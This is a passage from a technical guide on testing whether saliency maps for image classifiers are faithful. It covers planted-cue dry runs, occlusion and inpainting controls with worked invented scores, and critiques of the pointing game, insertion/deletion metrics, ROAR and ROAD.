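A method may also work on the test network but fail on the original, and this is harder to rule out. RISE's uneven results on the invented birds show that it can happen. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by calling a method faithful for a class of networks only if it passes on every network in that class. Passing on one network therefore doesn't prove that a method is faithful for the class, although failing on one is enough to disprove it. Building the test network from a copy of the original makes the two networks more alike, but further training will change how the copy responds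 to images and masks.

### A trial run for one odd highlight

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks with known evidence before anyone interprets maps of the real one. The following version is for an odd highlight on the tablecloth beside a fork:

1. Collect photographs of forks and spoons, and set some aside for testing. Make two copies of the original network and replace the last layer of each with one that has two outputs, "fork" and "spoon".
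2. Design a cue, such as a small printed pattern, with the same size and position as the odd highlight. It should be about as conspicuous as whatever lies under the highlight.
3. Train the first copy on randomly assigned labels, with the cue in every photograph labelled "fork" and in no others. Train the second copy, the control, on the true labels, with the cue in a random half of each class so that it carries no information.
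4. Take test photographs without the cue that each network labels "spoon", and add the cue. The first network should switch to "fork" at least 85% of the time and the control less than 10% of the time. This check needs no fill, because the untouched photographs show what lies behind the cue.
5. Draw maps for "fork" on test photographs that contain the cue. Use both methods, with the same settings that produced the original maps. Tuning them until they find the cue would make the result useless for judging those maps.
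6. For RISE or HiPe, select as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the cue contains, and count the cue as highlighted if more than half of them lie on it. For Extremal Perturbation, count it as highlighted if the mask covers more than half of it.

Highlighting the cue counts as a hit for the first network and a false alarm for the control. Both counts are needed because a method that always highlights the cue's location would score a hit every time. An Extremal Perturbation mask that keeps 40% of the image may also cover the cue by chance, and the false alarms on the control measure how often that happens.

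Suppose a method has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, each out of 100 photographs. If there was a 50% chance that the original network relied on a region before the method highlighted it, the highlight raises that chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. With 60 false alarms, the chance would rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, so the highlight would be weak evidence. These percentages are only a rough guide because they assume that the method does as well on the original network as on the copies.

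The same procedure can test Cooper and colleagues' suspicion that RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed the fork because it was too small. The planted cue would have the fork's size, shape and position. If both methods usually miss the cue, their settings are probably too coarse for an object of that size. If they usually find it, size alone is a poor explanation, and missing context becomes a more plausible one, because the planted cue doesn't depend on context.

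## Testing the highlighted region on the network itself

The most direct check is to alter the highlighted part of the image, run the network again and measure how much the class score changes. Almost any alteration changes the score a little, so the result is meaningful only when compared with the results for other regions and other kinds of alteration.

### Hiding the region and keeping only the region

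Call the disputed region R. If hiding R lowers the score a lot, the network needs R in this photograph. If the score stays high when only R is visible, R is a sufficient region. These steps measure both:

1. Fix the outline of R before measuring anything. If two methods disagree, cut both maps to the same area, such as the top 5% of pixels.
2. Record the logit and the probability for the untouched photograph.
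3. Hide R and record the score. Then hide everything except R and record it again.
4. Repeat step 3 with at least three clearly different fills, such as the average colour, a heavy blur and texture copied from elsewhere in the photograph.
5. Place the outline of R at 19 random positions that don't overlap R, and repeat steps 3 and 4 at each.
6. For each fill, rank R among the 19 copies.

If the position of R made no difference, R would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest drop.

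The copies need the same shape and area as R. The network may respond to a region's border, and a 50 by 50 pixel square has a border of 200 pixels, while a 20 by 125 pixel strip with the same area has a border of 290. The surroundings matter too, so if R lies on a tablecloth, some of the copies should as well.

A fill that the method didn't use is a much better test of the highlighted region than the method's own fill. Replacing a HiPe highlight with its average colour will usually lower the score again, because that is how HiPe found it. Likewise, a preservation mask from Extremal Perturbation will usually keep the score high under blur. Repeating the method's own operation can still expose a software error.

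### Edits that still look like photographs

Several fills can share a fault, because all of them may leave a patch that no camera would record. Natural edits reduce this problem:

- Inpainting covers R with plausible background, as Shetty and colleagues did when they erased objects from COCO photographs. The painting network may put back something similar, such as a knife where the fork was, so someone has to look at each result.
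- Cropping puts R outside the frame without inventing any pixels. The rest of the picture becomes larger when the software resizes it, so the control is a crop of the same width on the opposite side.
- Moving the object tests its surroundings. If the "fork" score falls when the fork moves from the cloth to a bare part of the same table, the cloth may matter. A new photograph of the rearranged table is better than moving pixels on a screen.
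- Pasting R into photographs without a fork tests whether R carries evidence for "fork" by itself. The control is a patch of the same shape from an unrelated photograph.

Pasting needs a control because the edit itself can disturb a network, whatever the patch contains. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which classifiers were fragile when researchers transplanted an object from one image into another.

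Some evidence suggests that changing one thing at a time in an image predicts how a network will fail. In You's experiment, classifiers were trained to name the shape of a computer-drawn object in front of a wall whose colour usually matched the shape. The experiment then changed only the wall colour or only the shape, and compared the classifiers' responses as the two versions of the image gradually appeared. Across 52 snapshots from training, a stronger response to the wall went with a larger loss of accuracy when the pairing of colours and shapes was reversed (a correlation of 0.936).

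The size of a response is not enough to identify a model's behaviour, however. In a test of 72 models on photographs with swapped backgrounds, size alone identified the behaviour in 35.0% of cases where the score had moved by nearly the same amount, close to guessing among three possibilities. Also considering how the response related to the difference between the two complete images raised this to 96.4%. It is therefore important to record the score of the complete edited photograph, even when the masked versions already seem to give an answer.

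One photograph may also be unusual, so the test needs repeating on others of the same class. For a highlight on a tablecloth, one could collect 50 new photographs of forks on tablecloths and, in each, separately inpaint a patch of cloth beside the fork and a control patch elsewhere. If the cloth beside the fork mattered no more than the control patch, inpainting it would cause the larger drop in about 25 photographs. By chance, it would do so in 30 or more about one time in ten, but in 40 or more only about once in 84,000. The average size of the drop also matters, because with enough photographs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

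### A worked example with invented scores

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network gives a photograph of a laid table a "fork" logit of 9.0. HiPe highlights the fork, and RISE highlights a patch of checked tablecloth beside it. Each region covers 5% of the image. The table lists the "fork" logit after each edit:

| | Average colour | Blur | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork hidden | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
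| Cloth patch hidden | 6.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Random region hidden (average of 19) | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Only the fork visible | 7.5 | 7.9 | – |
| Only the cloth patch visible | 1.9 | 3.1 | – |
| Only a random region visible (average of 19) | 2.0 | 3.2 | – |

The last three rows have no inpainting scores because the painting network would have to invent 95% of the picture.

Hiding the fork lowers the logit by at least 3.4, regardless of what replaces the fork's pixels, while hiding a random region lowers it by at most 0.5. Showing the network only the fork also preserves most of the score. The HiPe highlight therefore marks something that the network uses in this photograph.

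Replacing the cloth patch with the average colour lowers the logit by 2.6, but blurring it lowers the logit by only 0.3 and inpainting it by 0.2, much like a random region. RISE normally fills masked areas with the average colour, so its map would include the larger drop. That drop is probably caused by the masking itself, perhaps because a flat patch on checked cloth looks like an envelope. Checking whether the network labels any of the masked images "envelope" would help test this explanation.

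Suppose the follow-up tests all find little effect specific to the cloth. Cropping out the patch leaves the logit at 8.9. Inpainting the cloth lowers the score more than inpainting a control patch in 27 of 50 other photographs. Pasting either the cloth or a control patch into photographs of spoons raises the "fork" logit by 0.1. The next step would be to run RISE with a blur fill and see whether the highlight moves to the fork.

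Suppose instead that hiding the cloth had lowered the logit to about 6.5 with every fill and with inpainting, that the same thing happened in 44 of the 50 photographs, and that pasting the cloth beside a spoon raised the "fork" logit by 2. The RISE and HiPe highlights would then both be correct, because the network would be using both regions. Whether this is a model failure depends on the network's purpose. A network that sorts cutlery on a conveyor belt shouldn't need a tablecloth, but one that searches a collection of holiday photographs might work well enough while relying on one.

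### Reading the results

| Result for region R | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Hiding R lowers the score more than the controls do, with every fill, with natural edits and in many photographs, and R is something the network shouldn't use | Model failure |
| R has no more effect than the controls in any test, even with the method's own fill and with rival regions hidden | Method failure, including a search that stopped at a poor mask |
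| R matters with one fill, or only in masked images, but not in natural edits | Masked-image effect |
| R alone gives a high score and hiding R changes little, but hiding R and a rival region together lowers the score sharply | Redundant evidence, so both maps may be right |
| Hiding R lowers the score sharply, but R alone gives a low score | The network needs R together with other parts, so a removal map and a sufficiency map may differ correctly |

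Hiding the rival regions matters when deciding whether the saliency method failed. If they stay visible, a second fork elsewhere in the photograph could make a correct highlight on the first fork look like an error.

Blur can also give a misleading negative result. If inpainting R lowers the score but blurring it does not, the network may be using a colour or a rough shape that survives the blur.

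Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that did well on test images but relied on rulers, which were present when dermatologists already suspected cancer. A saliency map that highlights the ruler would look absurd but be correct, because the failure is in the model. Painting out the ruler, or placing one beside a harmless spot, would test that explanation within minutes.

### Odd regions that came from the network and its data

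Carter and colleagues also traced, in detail, meaningless-looking regions to networks and their training data. They looked for very small sets of pixels that keep the predicted class's probability above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are replaced with the average colour. Their procedure hides the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least and repeats this until all pixels are hidden. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability passes the threshold. This would take about 4 billion runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph, so they wrote a faster version that uses gradients to hide 100 pixels at a time.

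On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, 2 to 3% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence, and they looked like scattered dots. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the image for 90% confidence, and those pixels clustered near the borders. They mostly traced the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and lay in the sky in a photograph of a traffic light.

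A map like that could easily come from a faulty method, so Carter and colleagues ran a series of controls. For the main one, they kept 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 picture, chosen either by their procedure or at random. They tested the original networks on these pictures, and also trained new networks on them. For a ResNet18, the accuracies were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
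|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 95.2% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the original network responded to the particular pixels and not just to a mostly blank picture. Four people who saw the selected pixels named the class correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full pictures.

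Carter and colleagues also found a method failure in their own results. For a smaller network, ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge. They suspected the procedure was breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties, the cluster moved towards the centre. The faster procedure also chose different pixels from the original one, mostly near the edges, but its sets were just as sufficient and as meaningless to people.

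These controls rule out a simple bug, but they don't rule out an effect of masking the image. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected using one ResNet18 to another with the same design and training data, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. They conclude that the networks had learned to rely on different patterns. But each network may instead have its own odd reactions to nearly blank images, which the search found.

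"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" trained new networks on only the selected pixels to show that the patterns are real signals in the data. ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy on full pictures but 94.9% on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, which is close to ResNet18's accuracy. A network should not do better with a twentieth of each picture unless the choice of pixels adds information. It probably does here, because the procedure chose pixels that preserve ResNet18's prediction, so their arrangement can reveal that prediction. Painting all the selected pixels the same colour and training again would test this. If accuracy stayed high, the pixels' positions alone would be enough to predict the label.

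The ImageNet results are even weaker on this point. An Inception v3 trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, while one trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%. When the correct label only had to be among the network's top five guesses, the network trained on random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

So the case is strong evidence that networks can be confident about pixels that mean nothing to people, and that even randomly scattered pixels hold a lot of information about the class. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on the plate when the pizza is in view. Removing the pizza from the photograph while keeping the plate and table would test that directly, but Carter and colleagues don't report doing this.

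### The pointing game

Papers usually compare saliency methods by their average scores over thousands of images. The best-known scores do not establish which of two maps is right about one photograph. The pointing game, for example, only checks whether a map's highest point falls on the labelled object.

The published results on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, don't even agree on which method is better. All of these are percentages for a ResNet-50 on the full test set:

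| | Petsiuk and colleagues | Fong and colleagues | Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 88.9 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Extremal Perturbation | – | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| HiPe | – | – | 85.6 |

Cooper and colleagues took the RISE score from its original paper, but Fong and colleagues reran RISE with their own software. The 86.3 for Extremal Perturbation is harder to explain. The HiPe paper's scores for the six gradient and activation methods are within 0.1 points of those from Fong and colleagues. But it credits them to a 2019 book chapter by Fong and Vedaldi instead of the paper that introduced Extremal Perturbation, and the chapter may have used a different version of the method. The comparison by Fong and colleagues is safer because they ran both RISE and Extremal Perturbation in the same software. But rerunning RISE changed its score by as much as the gap between the two methods.

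Methods with similar average scores can also disagree in many individual cases. If RISE hits the object in 86.4% of cases and Extremal Perturbation in 88.9%, one could hit while the other misses in anywhere from 2.5% to 24.7% of cases. On the subset of difficult images, where they score 78.8% and 78.7%, this could happen in up to 42.5% of cases. Even when both methods hit a large object, they can point to completely different parts of it. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on the full set.

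The larger problem is that a faithful map can count as a miss, as in the example of the fridge and the microwave. With the cancer classifier, a map that always outlined the skin spot would count as a hit and hide the fault.

Other localisation scores have the same weakness. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared the maps of 11 networks with regions marked by annotators. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the map's weight fell inside the marked region. They rightly conclude that accuracy may not show whether a network uses that region, but the low score doesn't show whether the network or the map failed. The score also depends on the size of the region. In their X-rays of collapsed lungs, the region covered only 1.4% of the image on average, so even a uniform map would score close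 to zero.

Jessica Rumbelow, an AI researcher, makes a related argument about the representations inside networks. A network might store what people regard as one concept in several unconnected places, and a method that correctly showed this could be "seen as a method failure". Researchers can also easily tune a method until its results look sensible. She concludes that good tests are usually causal, such as steering, which pushes a network's internal values in a chosen direction, and patching, which replaces some of those values with values from another run. She says her own small experiments of this kind are not yet conclusive.

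The same argument applies to images. Hiding the tablecloth or pasting it beside a spoon serves the same purpose as patching, because we can test the highlighted region by the network's response instead of judging whether the highlight looks reasonable.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that don't depend on human annotations. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, most important first. A low value is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve as pixels are restored to a blurred image, again most important first, so a high value is better.

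On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both scores, with lower deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and higher insertion (0.727 against 0.677). The two scores can also rank methods differently. When Cooper and colleagues tested 1,000 VOC images, HiPe had the best insertion score (0.67, against 0.65 for RISE and 0.62 for Extremal Perturbation), but RISE had the best deletion score (0.39, against 0.42 and 0.45 for the other two).

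These scores are computed by intervening on the network, but each one favours a particular definition of importance. In the four-cell image, either A or B is enough for a score of 1. A map that ranks the cells A, B, C, D produces the deletion curve 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an area of 0.375. A preservation map may mark only A and leave the other cells tied. If the software breaks the tie by removing B last, the curve is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and the area is 0.875. The preservation map then looks much worse on deletion, even though it correctly marks A as sufficient. The insertion score is 0.875 for both maps.

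Problems with the fill also affect the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour rather than a blur for deletion because a classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. They started insertion from a blurred image partly because this gave higher scores for every method. Both choices are sensible, but other choices can change which method scores best.

Brunke and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a flamingo. They made one RISE map and one Grad-CAM map, then removed pixels one at a time, starting with the most important. Grad-CAM scored better when they filled the removed pixels with the average colour, but RISE scored better when they used blur, even though the network, photograph and maps were the same. When they used blur but removed the least important pixels first, Grad-CAM scored better again.

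The method that scored better also changed between photographs, with Grad-CAM ahead for a chimpanzee and RISE for a beacon. Brunke and colleagues add that the scores don't adjust for the starting probability. An image that starts at 0.4 can fall less than one that starts at 0.9, so it counts for less in an average. They show these reversals on single images and don't say how often they occur.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether such scores rank saliency methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test pictures. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha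 was 0.48, when they replaced the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. When they used random colours instead, it was 0.22.

The ranking of methods can change between pictures without the score being at fault, because one method may be better on frogs and another on ships. Such differences cannot explain why the overall winner changed from gradient × input to SHAP when the fill changed but the maps and the network stayed the same. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best performers, although it ignores the network. They tested only one network, did not test RISE or Extremal Perturbation, and present their results as a warning that such scores can be unreliable.

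More recent methods make these scores even less independent. TRACE, by Gu and colleagues, searches for the regions that give the highest score when everything else is hidden, which is nearly what insertion measures. In one example, starting from a TRACE mask raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. This shows that the search worked, but not that the regions matter as much in the untouched image. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe has a similar advantage, because it makes its maps by altering images in much the same way as the test does.

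Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE masks to two models that answer questions about images, in cases where the models had wrongly reported an object. A single mask corrected the answer in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for the other. This is useful for correcting answers, but showing that the region caused the original mistake would also require testing masks of the same size elsewhere in the image and natural edits of the region.

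### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is meant to avoid testing a network on masked images unlike those it was trained on. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, ROAR makes a saliency map of every training image, removes the pixels the map ranks as most important, and trains a new network on what is left. If the maps are right, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

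Training a network on masked images greatly improves its ability to recognise them. In experiments by Carter and colleagues, an ordinary Inception v3 recognised 0.75% of ImageNet photographs from a random 10% of their pixels, while one trained on such images recognised 64.5%. Much of the ordinary network's failure therefore came from unfamiliarity with masked images rather than from missing information.

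But Tomsett and colleagues point out that ROAR cannot score an individual map and requires a lot of computation. It also measures what a new network can learn, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original network recognises forks by the tablecloth, and the maps correctly highlight the tablecloth. ROAR removes the tablecloth from every training photograph, and the new network learns to recognise the forks themselves. Its accuracy barely falls, so the faithful maps get a poor score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as the selected pixels probably did in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

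ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the original network without retraining it, so it takes much less computation than ROAR. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect. However, a smooth fill can preserve colours and rough shapes from around the edge of the region, and it looks unnatural when the region is large. For a single disputed highlight, ROAD's fill is best used as an additional fill in step 4, with the same random regions.
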